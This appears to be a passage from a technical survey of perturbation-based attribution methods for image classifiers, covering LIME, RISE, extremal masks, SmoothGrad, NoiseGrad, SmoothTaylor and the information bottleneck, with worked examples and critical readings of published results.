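LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the network near one image with a linear model. For photographs, it first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then hides random combinations of superpixels, runs the network on each altered image, and finds the weights w that minimise

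Σ_z π(z) · [f(x_z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]² + Ω(w).

Here z is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible, and x_z is the corresponding image. The factor π(z) gives more influence to images closer to the original, and Ω(w) penalises explanations that use many superpixels. The attribution of superpixel i is its weight wᵢ.

We can fit this model to the dog detector by hand, leaving out the penalty. The detector scores 1 if at least one cue is visible and 0 if neither is. If all four images count equally, the best fit has w₀ = 0.25 and a weight of 0.5 for each cue. It predicts 1.25 with both cues, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, so every prediction is off by 0.25. If each hidden cue halves an image's importance, the weights fall to ⅓, and if each divides it by ten, they fall to 0.09. A user can therefore move LIME from the Shapley answer for this detector almost to the occlusion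 answer by making π(z) decline faster.

LIME's random sampling adds further variation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP based on LIME, chooses how much each masked image counts in the fit so that the linear model's weights estimate Shapley values. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that Kernel SHAP's approximations assume independent features and a linear model.

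RISE also uses random masks but doesn't fit a model. It draws a coarse grid, hides each cell with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it slightly at random. If M is the mask, with Mᵢ = 1 where pixel i is visible, the attribution is

aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) · Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ],

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel and E is the average over masks. Apart from the soft edges that enlarging creates, this is simply the average score over all masks that leave pixel i visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows.

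If the masks hide each of the detector's cues half the time, the ears and the tail both get an attribution of 1, because one visible cue is enough. A patch of grass gets 0.75, the average score over all masks, even though it has no effect on the detector. A RISE attribution is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others in the same map, and the attributions don't add up to the score.

### Searching for the most important region

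Instead of averaging over thousands of masks, we can search for one that has a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat the mask as a set of adjustable numbers, with m = 1 where the image stays intact and m = 0 where it disappears. In their "deletion game", the aim is to destroy the score for class c while hiding as little as possible:

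minimise λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The first term measures how much of the image is hidden, λ sets the penalty for hiding it, and Φ(x; m) is the altered image. A "preservation game" instead finds the smallest region that keeps the score high. The two games select different regions for the dog detector. Either the ears or the tail alone keeps the score high, so deletion has to hide both, while preservation keeps only one.

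Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, which requires access to the network's gradients. They start with a circular mask in the centre of the image, just large enough to produce 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image. If they started with the intact photograph, the search could stall because the gradient may be close to zero there.

If the search can set every part of the mask freely, it often finds a pattern that lowers the network's score without hiding the object. In one photograph, the mask drew sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of hiding a pole. In another, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. The objective rewards any fall in the score, and networks can respond erratically to patterns that never occur in natural images. These masks reveal a weakness of the network, but they don't show what it uses in ordinary photographs.

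Fong and Vedaldi made such patterns harder to produce. They optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarged it, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the mask at random so that it could not depend on exact pixel positions. They also blurred the hidden region, because constant colours and noise create sharp edges more easily. In a test on a photograph of a truck, covering the area indicated by one of these masks with a box greatly reduced the truck score, whereas covering the back bumper, which another method had highlighted, raised it from 0.717 to 0.850.

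The user must choose how heavily to weigh these penalties for size and irregularity against the score, and different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the mask's area in advance. Among all sufficiently smooth masks that keep a given fraction of the image, they look for the one with the highest score. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score, usually that of the intact photograph.

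The method enforces the area by sorting the mask's values and heavily penalizing any difference from an ideal list. For a mask of ten pixels that should keep 20% of the image, the ideal list is eight zeros and two ones. The method enforces smoothness by building the mask out of soft-edged discs and giving each pixel the largest value that any nearby disc assigns to it. Averaging these values, as ordinary smoothing does, would leave much of the mask half transparent. Taking the largest value allows the mask to reach 1 but still prevents it from changing sharply between neighboring pixels. Smoothness does more than the fixed area to rule out adversarial patterns, because it prevents fine swirls, while the fixed area makes the masks easier to compare.

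For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher on its own than the whole image did. Hiding the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. In the validation photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set with 1,000 classes, revealing a larger area scored at least as high as revealing a smaller one in 98.45% of cases, up to the smallest area that matched the intact image's score. This suggests the network usually accumulates evidence steadily as more of the object appears.

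An extremal mask also proves that no smaller smooth mask would be enough, but only if the search found the best mask, and gradient methods can miss it. The method returns only one region for each mask size, so for the dog detector it could report the ears without showing that the tail would have worked equally well.

### Two ways to reduce the cost

Another kind of search divides the image into regions and ranks them greedily. At each step it tries every remaining region, keeps the one that improves the explanation most, and tries all the others again. Each trial runs the network twice, once with only the chosen regions visible and once with only those regions hidden. The combined score is

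G(S) = s_ins(S) + 1 − s_del(S),

where s_ins is the model's score in the first case and s_del its score in the second. This copes well with redundant cues. For the dog detector, G is 0 with no cues chosen, 1 with either and 2 with both, so each cue adds the same amount. But 50 regions require 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 trials, or 2,550 runs of the network, and 100 regions require 10,100.

*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model runs by not retesting regions that looked unpromising. Its algorithm scans all the regions, accepts the best, and compares the others with it. It shortlists strong candidates, drops very weak ones, and leaves the rest for the next scan. It then retests only the leading candidates on the shortlist and starts a new scan when the gains become small. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions if the image consists of a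 limited number of meaningful blocks and the first region from each block supplies nearly all of that block's value.

On photographs that the image classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 identified correctly, PhaseWin used 872 runs on average, compared with 1,736 for greedy search. The area under the insertion curve was 0.799 for PhaseWin, 0.824 for greedy search and 0.636 for RISE, which used 5,000 runs. Across nine classification experiments, PhaseWin reached 92.5% of greedy search's insertion score, while greedy search needed 1.83 times as many runs. PhaseWin's lowest result was 86.8%, when explaining the correct class for misclassified photographs.

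The reduction in runs was larger for object detection. With 50 regions on the COCO dataset, PhaseWin needed 537 runs instead of 2,549, and the insertion score fell from 0.520 to 0.479. Gu and colleagues also report a reduction of more than 20 times for some misclassified objects, but they seem to compare PhaseWin on 50 regions with greedy search on 100. If so, much of that reduction would come from using fewer regions.

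*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) moves the computation into training by teaching a second network, the explainer, to produce a heat map for a particular classifier in a single pass. The training objective combines the deletion and insertion scores. These depend on the order of the pixels, and sorting has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the strict ranking with a soft one in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. It also ranks grid cells of varying sizes, because ranking single pixels would encourage the explainer to exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

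Schinagl and colleagues compared their method, AHA, with existing ones on a vision transformer. TIS removes groups of patches, and MDA searches for the best order separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
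| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

The refinement steps briefly continue training the explainer on the image being explained. The initial training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors, and a new classifier normally requires a new explainer. When that training time is included, AHA becomes faster than MDA after about 1,200 heat maps and faster than TIS after about 14,000.

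AHA was trained to optimise these scores, so they favour it. Schinagl and colleagues also used two measures that were not part of the training. AHA came first on one (0.555, against 0.543 for TIS) and second on the other (0.471, against 0.497 for MDA). Both measures still involve removing parts of the image in order of attribution, so they are only partly independent of the training objective.

Another of their experiments shows that a learned explainer can miss a fault in the classifier under examination. They retrained the classifier with a small white circle in every photograph of sunglasses, until it labelled all such photographs correctly. The explainer, which had been trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Its map shifted towards the circle only after several refinement steps with the new classifier. Without refinement, the explainer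 produces its map without running the classifier, so the map can reflect what a typical classifier would use instead of what this one uses.

### Hidden patches make unnatural images

The main objection to all these methods is that a photograph with a grey square looks unlike anything in the network's training data. If the dog score falls when the square covers the dog, the network may have needed to see the dog, or the square itself may have disrupted the network. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites an experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet photograph. DeiT-S, a transformer, kept an accuracy of 70%, while ResNet50, a convolutional network, fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Half of every photograph was still visible, so ResNet50 probably failed more because of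 how it reacts to gaps than because it needed the missing parts.

Blurring the hidden region avoids hard edges, but it preserves broad colours and shapes. It hardly changes a clear sky, so it will not reveal that the network uses the sky's colour. The outline of a hidden region can also reveal what was there, as when the blurred area is shaped like a dog. Vision transformers accept a variable number of patches, so a method can leave out the hidden ones, as TIS does. This removes the need for a filler, though an image with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network.

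A generative model can fill the hidden region with something plausible. The altered image then looks natural, but the result depends on the generative model as well as the classifier. If a dog's tail is hidden and the generative model replaces it with a new one, the score will not change, even if the classifier relies heavily on tails. Infilling measures what the rest of the image fails to reveal about the hidden part, which is useful but differs from how the classifier uses that part.

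If a network is trained on masked images, gaps are no longer unusual inputs for it. *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification* (2019) found that a ResNet50 trained on images with random patches missing could handle images with up to half their area hidden on average, the most the experiment tried. AlexNet, an older network, could handle only about 10%. Training with masks is probably the best solution for someone still building a classifier. It helps less with a network already in use, because retraining produces a different network, which may rely on other parts of the image. Retraining after each removal, which some researchers do to test attributions, has the same drawback.

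### Minimal sufficient explanations

A single heat map can't show that either the ears or the tail would be enough. Jiang and colleagues instead list all the small sets of patches they can find that are enough by themselves. A minimal sufficient explanation is a set N for which

f_c(N) ≥ 0.9 · f_c(I),

and no smaller set within N meets the same condition. Here f_c(I) is the class probability for the whole image, and f_c(N) is the probability when only the patches in N are sharp and the rest are blurred. The dog detector has two such sets, one containing the ears and the other the tail. The product model x₁·x₂ has only one, which contains both features.

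Jiang and colleagues divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 grids and searched for these sets in thirteen networks. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the subsets that still gave at least half the original probability. The averages per image for six of the networks were:

| Network | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Subsets keeping at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
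| VGG19 (older convolutional) | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50-C2 (convolutional, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional, transformer-like design) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call networks such as Swin-T compositional because these networks combine evidence from many patches, so hiding one patch lowers their confidence only a little. Networks such as ResNet50-C2 are more disjunctive: any of several small sets of patches can be enough for a decision, but their confidence drops quickly once a set is incomplete. Training DeiT-S to imitate a convolutional network made it much more disjunctive.

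The difference mainly came from how a network rescaled its internal values, not from whether it used convolution or attention. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, uses statistics from many training images and made networks more disjunctive. Networks were more compositional with layer normalisation, which is common in transformers and uses only the values from the current image.

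The subset counts need careful interpretation. A set of six patches has only 64 subsets, so ten such sets could supply at most 640, far fewer than ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360. Either a minority of photographs with much larger sets raise the average, or the procedure counts some subsets more than once. The counts may also partly reflect how well each network tolerates blur, since every test image was mostly blurred.

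Even so, the results matter when comparing occlusion maps across architectures. In a disjunctive network, any of several sets of patches is enough to support the output. Covering one patch leaves other sets intact, so the score may hardly change whichever patch is covered. A nearly blank map from such a network is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the object.

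## What does adding noise show?

Unlike hiding, which removes part of an image entirely, adding noise lets the user choose how much to disturb it, from a faint grain to complete replacement. Researchers usually use Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to each value. These numbers are drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s, which is the noise level. Noise can be added to the whole image, to one feature at a time, to the network's weights, or to the values that one layer passes to the next.

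### Reverse correlation

Psychologists used noise to study human perception well before anyone applied it to deep networks. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces the idea to work by Ahumada and Lovell on hearing, though most later experiments concern vision. In reverse correlation, a person makes the same judgement about many noisy images, such as whether two line segments are aligned. The experimenter averages the noise from the trials answered "aligned" and subtracts the average noise from the other trials to get a classification image. A spot in this image is bright if extra brightness there makes the person say "aligned" more often. Where the noise doesn't affect the answer, it averages out.

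The method relies on a simple model of the observer, which Murray, Bennett and Sekuler describe in *Optimal methods for calculating classification images*. The model is linear up to the final decision. The observer multiplies each pixel by the matching value in an internal template, adds up the products, and decides based on the total, perhaps with some random error. For such an observer, the classification image recovers the template up to a scale factor.

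Noise experiments on people are slow. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, early studies that showed people only noise needed thousands of trials per person, and laying the noise over a blurred base image cut this to several hundred. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number. For example, Duwell and Greenberg (2025) tailor the noise in *Psychophysical Reverse Correlation Experiments are Accelerated via Novel Tailored Noise Generation*. Networks can be tested much faster, since one graphics processor can run a million small noise images through a large classifier in about two minutes.

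### Classification images of neural networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, generated a million noise images of 28 by 28 pixels and fed them to a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then averaged the noise images that the network had assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and the shapes began to appear with only 10,000 images. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares strokes with many other digits.

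To see how much information the averages carried, Borji and Lin used them as templates. They multiplied each test digit by all ten templates and chose the template with the largest total. They repeated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier that scored 92.5% on the same task.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10% |
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
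| Noise averages from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Looking like a digit is a poor sign that a noise average has captured what the classifier uses. In the table, the averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many images correctly as those from the convolutional network. This is a reason to doubt Borji and Lin's suggestion that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, which they base on the networks' digit-like averages. The drop from 99.2% to 25.8% also shows that one linear template per class captures little of the convolutional network.

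The results were weaker on photographs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages did not resemble the classes and classified 23.7% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, the templates from the best network reached 0.18% accuracy, compared with 0.1% by chance, and 564 classes received no noise images. Two other networks put all one million noise images into a single class. This may be partly because these networks were trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the noise images were only 32 by 32.

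Classification images were more useful for detecting a planted fault. Borji and Lin put a small cross in the top-left corner of half the zeros in a training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. The trained network classified ordinary digits almost perfectly, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the fault, but it labelled every zero with a cross as a one. The classification images showed a strong spot in that corner. Making them required no examples of the altered digits, which an engineer looking for such a fault would probably not have. Gradients averaged over the training images showed the spot much more faintly.

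Averages of pure noise describe a network's general tendencies. Adding the noise to a chosen image brings the method closer to attribution, because it tests the network's response to that image. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* did this with VGG-Face, a face-recognition network retrained to classify gender. The experimenters blended an average female face into an average male one in 500 steps and picked the step where the network's output was most ambiguous, with a 54% probability of "female". They then laid random wave patterns of five sizes over this face. When the base image is so close to the boundary between the two answers, even weak noise can change the network's answer.

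### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs are full of speckle. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that much of it arises because the gradient fluctuates sharply when the image changes slightly. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal.

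SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + eₖ),

where each eₖ is a fresh sample of noise. With the classifier Inception v3, a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel value gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found these maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background.

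*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* judges the maps only by eye and acknowledges that the speckle may be faithful, since pixels scattered across the image could be central to the network's decision. In that case, SmoothGrad would remove accurate information and leave a more pleasing picture.

Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 with a noise level of 0.15 exceeds 1 in about 37% of copies. No real image contains such a value, so the network's gradient there may mean little. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to these samples, estimates their share at about 12.6%, and proposes adapting the sampling to avoid them.

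### How reverse correlation and SmoothGrad are related

Reverse correlation uses only the model's answers, while SmoothGrad needs its gradients. For Gaussian noise they nevertheless estimate the same thing, because

E[e · f(x + e)] = s² · E[∇f(x + e)],

where E is the average over the noise e. On the left, we multiply each noise pattern by the score it produced and average the results, which is reverse correlation with a score in place of a yes-or-no answer. On the right is s² times the SmoothGrad map.

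The proof takes a few lines. Let p(e) be the probability density of the noise. For a Gaussian, its slope in the direction of pixel i is

∂p/∂eᵢ = −(eᵢ/s²) · p(e), so eᵢ · p(e) = −s² · ∂p/∂eᵢ.

The left side of the identity, for pixel i, is therefore

∫ eᵢ · f(x + e) · p(e) de = −s² ∫ f(x + e) · ∂p/∂eᵢ de.

Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f and reverses the sign, which gives s² ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + e) · p(e) de. The boundary term vanishes because p falls to zero far faster than a network's score can grow.

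Both sides also equal s² times the gradient of a blurred model, F(x) = E[f(x + e)], which scores an image by averaging the original model's scores over noisy copies of it. SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of F, not of f. This form of the identity also covers yes-or-no answers coded as 0 or 1. Such an answer has no useful gradient because it is flat except where it jumps, but the probability that a noisy copy gets a "yes" changes smoothly with the image. The classification image is proportional to the gradient of that probability. Borji and Lin's noise images had no digit underneath, so the averages of these images describe the network around a featureless image, far from the digits it was trained on.

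The two estimates need very different numbers of noisy images. Suppose f is linear, with d pixel values of equal weight. SmoothGrad gets the exact answer from one noisy image, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. If we treat the network as a black box and use only its scores, the noise in all the other pixels interferes with the estimate for each one. Even after we subtract the average score, the relative error with N noisy images is about √(d/N). An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 images per pixel value, or 78,400 for a 28 by 28 pixel digit and 15 million for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph.

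### The noise level changes the attribution

The dog detector f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) shows how blurring affects a saturated score. At (1, 1), where both cues are clear, the plain gradient is zero. When noise e₁ and e₂ is added to the cues, the gradient is (1, 1) if the noisy cues sum to less than 1, and (0, 0) otherwise. Each cue's SmoothGrad attribution is therefore the probability that e₁ + e₂ is less than −1. At noise level s, e₁ + e₂ has a standard deviation of √2 · s. For s = 0.5, −1 is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability is 0.08. For s = 1.0, the probability is 0.24.

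The attribution triples between the two cases, although the model and the image are the same. With more noise it keeps rising towards 0.5, the value that Integrated Gradients gives each cue, but no noise level reaches it. At a noise level of 0.2, the top of the range that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, the attribution is only 0.0002, so the noise that makes the cleanest pictures does almost nothing to correct saturation here. The attributions never sum to 1 at any of these levels, so they are not shares of the score. Each noise level gives the rates of change of a differently blurred detector, so a SmoothGrad map needs its noise level stated alongside it.

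### NoiseGrad

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues offer a different explanation of why SmoothGrad works. They observe that the recommended noise is strong enough to push many images across the boundary between classes, which noticeably lowers the network's accuracy. SmoothGrad may therefore collect gradients from near the boundary, where the output changes most steeply, as well as smooth out fluctuations.

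If so, moving the boundary should work as well as moving the image. NoiseGrad leaves the image alone and multiplies every weight in the network by a random number close to 1:

NG(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇f(x; W · ηⱼ),

where W is the list of trained weights and each ηⱼ contains random factors with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. To set σ, Bykov and colleagues increase it until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance. A combination, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the pixels and the weights at half strength. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats all three as one family, which adds noise in order to reduce noise.

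Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. They matched the backgrounds to the digits at random, so the background could not help the network. The figures are averages over 256 images:

| Method | Location on the digit (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
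| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

Adding noise helped most with stability and with finding the digit. It made the maps only slightly more informative about what the network uses. The faithfulness score, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of altering pixels, rose by 0.03 from the plain gradient to FusionGrad, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across images.

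Adding noise to the weights also gives different attributions from adding noise to the pixels. If we write the dog detector as min(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 1), with both weights equal to 1, noise of 0.5 in the weights gives each cue an attribution of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the same noise in the cues. The gradient is non-zero in the same proportion of samples, but each cue's gradient is its weight, and the noisy weights tend to be small in those samples. NoiseGrad also takes more computation, because a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels.

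### SmoothTaylor

SmoothGrad produces rates of change. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, wanted contributions, as in Integrated Gradients, but without a fixed baseline. They start from the first-order Taylor expansion around a nearby image z,

f(x) ≈ f(z) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z),

and average pixel i's term over many nearby images. If each z is the photograph plus Gaussian noise, the attribution is

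STᵢ = E[(xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z)] = −E[eᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + e)].

This has an odd consequence. In a linear model the gradient is a constant wᵢ, so the attribution is −wᵢ · E[eᵢ], which is zero for every pixel, however much the pixel matters. Applying the identity above to the gradient shows what the method measures instead:

STᵢ = −s² · E[∂²f/∂xᵢ²(x + e)].

This is the negative of the score's average curvature in the direction of pixel i. The dog detector's score curves only where it levels off. Each cue receives 0.05 at a noise level of 0.5 and 0.22 at 1.0.

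A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Goh and colleagues explain that very weak noise fails because all the samples stay in the photograph's region and have the same gradient. The formula further implies that the true average within one region is zero, so any non-zero values in the computed map come from using a limited number of samples. Goh and colleagues rescale each map to full brightness before displaying it, which would make this sampling error look like an attribution.

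They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran a deletion test that replaced 30 small regions with random values. Another test measured how much neighbouring pixels differed in the heat map, at several scales. The results for the classifier DenseNet121 were:

| Method | Area under the score curve (lower is better) | Roughness of the map (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 |
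| Integrated Gradients, 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.0001 | 23.45 | 1.79 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 0.5 | 21.25 | 1.23 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise 2 | 23.54 | 1.19 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise tuned to lower the score curve | 19.55 | 1.14 |
| SmoothTaylor, noise tuned to lower roughness | 22.14 | 0.99 |

With a well-chosen noise level, SmoothTaylor clearly beat Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, but it had only a small advantage on the score curve when Integrated Gradients averaged over several noise baselines. The tuned versions choose the best noise level for each photograph using the same measure that the table reports, which partly explains their low figures. The smoothest maps were also worse than maps made with a constant noise level of 0.5 at finding the regions the model depended on.

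### Noise in one feature at a time

We can also add noise to a single feature and record how much the output varies. For a linear model f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, independent noise of level sᵢ in each feature produces an output variance of

Var(f) = Σᵢ wᵢ² · sᵢ².

When only feature i is noisy, the output variance is the single term wᵢ² · sᵢ², so the variances for the separate features add up to the variance when all features are noisy. Because the weight is squared, a large variance shows that the output depends on the feature, but not whether the feature raises or lowers it.

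The ranking depends on how much noise each feature gets. In the investment model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, noise of one dollar in each investment produces variances of about 1.1 and 100, so the second investment looks far more important. If the noise is 1% of each holding, or 1,000 dollars and 10 dollars, the variances are about 1.1 million and 10,000, which reverses the order. Equal noise ranks features by their gradients, and noise proportional to their values ranks them by gradient times input. All pixels share one scale, but scales differ between regions of different sizes and between pixels and internal units.

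In nonlinear models, the separate variances no longer add up to the total. Because the tail is still there, noise in the ears alone changes the dog detector's score only if it lowers the ear cue by more than 1. At a noise level of 0.5, this gives a variance of 0.0014, and noise in the tail alone gives the same. Noise in both at once gives 0.014, nearly five times the sum of the separate variances. Testing one feature at a time therefore undervalues redundant cues, as occlusion does, and can completely miss an input that matters only in combination with others.

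*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) presents a noise-based attribution method for language models. For each token (a word or word fragment) in a prompt, the method finds the strongest noise that leaves the model's answer unchanged. It then adds noise at the smallest of these limits to one token at a time, and scores each token by how much the probability of the original answer falls. In tests on six language models and three tasks, the method had higher average faithfulness scores than nine others, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion. Using the smallest limit also worked better than using a fixed or random noise level.

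One could apply the same procedure to image patches or single video frames, but these results don't show how well it would work there. Its measure, the average fall in output, also requires a nonlinear model. In a linear model, noise raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the average fall would be zero and only the variance would reveal the feature.

### The information bottleneck

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses an optimiser to set the noise level separately for each position inside the network. The optimiser adds as much noise as it can while the network still recognises the object. Each position's attribution is the amount of information from it that must still get through.

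The noise goes into a middle layer, whose values still roughly follow the layout of the image. If R is the layer's original output, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is Gaussian noise with that unit's usual mean μ and standard deviation σ, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 pure noise replaces it. Adding noise to R without shrinking R would make the values larger than the later layers normally receive, so the method scales the signal down as it adds noise.

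To measure how much information about R survives in Z, Schulz and colleagues compare the distribution of Z for this image, P(Z|R), with the distribution Q(Z) of pure noise. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

L_I = E[ D_KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ].

For a single unit with r = (R − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which its value differs from its average, the divergence works out as

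−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1],

and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. A unit two standard deviations above its average, with λ = 0.5, passes on about 1.2 bits. At λ = 0 it passes on none, and the number grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

The optimiser then looks for the values of λ that minimise

L = L_CE + β · L_I,

where L_CE is the classification error and β sets the price of information. It starts with λ close to 1 everywhere, so the noise has almost no effect at first. It then takes ten steps, each averaged over ten samples of noise, and needs 100 runs of the network in total. A slight blur keeps the mask from breaking up into a grid. Adding up the bits over all units at each position and enlarging the result gives the heat map. In a second version, a separate network learns to predict the mask, which is faster for new images but was less accurate in the tests.

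L_I can overestimate the information that gets through but never underestimate it. Schulz and colleagues use this to guarantee that if a region scores zero bits, the network can classify the image correctly without it. Occlusion doesn't give this guarantee because it tests regions one at a time, whereas the bottleneck replaces all the zero-scored regions with noise together.

The guarantee holds only if the network still gives the right answer with the noise in place. When Schulz and colleagues set β very high, the mask discarded everything and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. A map of zeros in that case doesn't show what is unnecessary. The guarantee also applies to positions in the middle layer rather than to pixels. Each position responds to a wider area of the photograph, so information about a pixel may still get through at a neighbouring position.

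Schulz and colleagues note that a region with zero bits, though unnecessary, may still influence the network when there is no noise. They also note that the method may discard some of the evidence when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. For the dog detector, the optimiser could keep the ears and give the tail zero bits, much as an extremal mask could show only the ears. The map can also vary slightly between runs because the search is random.

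The bottleneck did well against older methods on two convolutional networks. The degradation score in the table is the area between two curves, one from removing the least important tiles first and the other from removing the most important first. The box score is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside a box around the object.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
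|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Schulz and colleagues' method leads by the most on the box score, which does not test faithfulness. Its lead on the degradation score is small for ResNet-50, and Schulz and colleagues had chosen its settings by their effect on the degradation score, while the other methods kept the settings their inventors recommended.

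Schulz and colleagues see the unit as another advantage, since bits have an absolute scale that allows comparisons between images and between models. These comparisons need care, because the number of bits also depends on β and on the layer that receives the noise. For the same network and image, a region with three bits at one value of β can have fewer at a higher value.

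## How much do these methods depend on the model being linear?

Gradients, occlusion, Shapley values and noise all give simple, closely related results for a linear model, and most of them have trouble with the two-cue dog detector. Whether these methods assume linearity depends on which of four meanings of "linear" is intended, because a method can depend on one of them without depending on the others.

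### Four meanings of "linear"

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂ shows how they differ. At the input (3, 1), its score is 10 and its gradient is (6, 1).

A first-order approximation replaces the function near this input with 10 + 6(x₁ − 3) + (x₂ − 1). If x₁ rises to 3.1, the approximation gives 10.6 and the true score is 10.61. If x₁ rises to 5, the approximation gives 22 and the true score is 26. The approximation is close for the small change because the function is nearly linear around this input. This property is called local linearity, and anyone who uses a gradient to predict the effect of a change relies on it.

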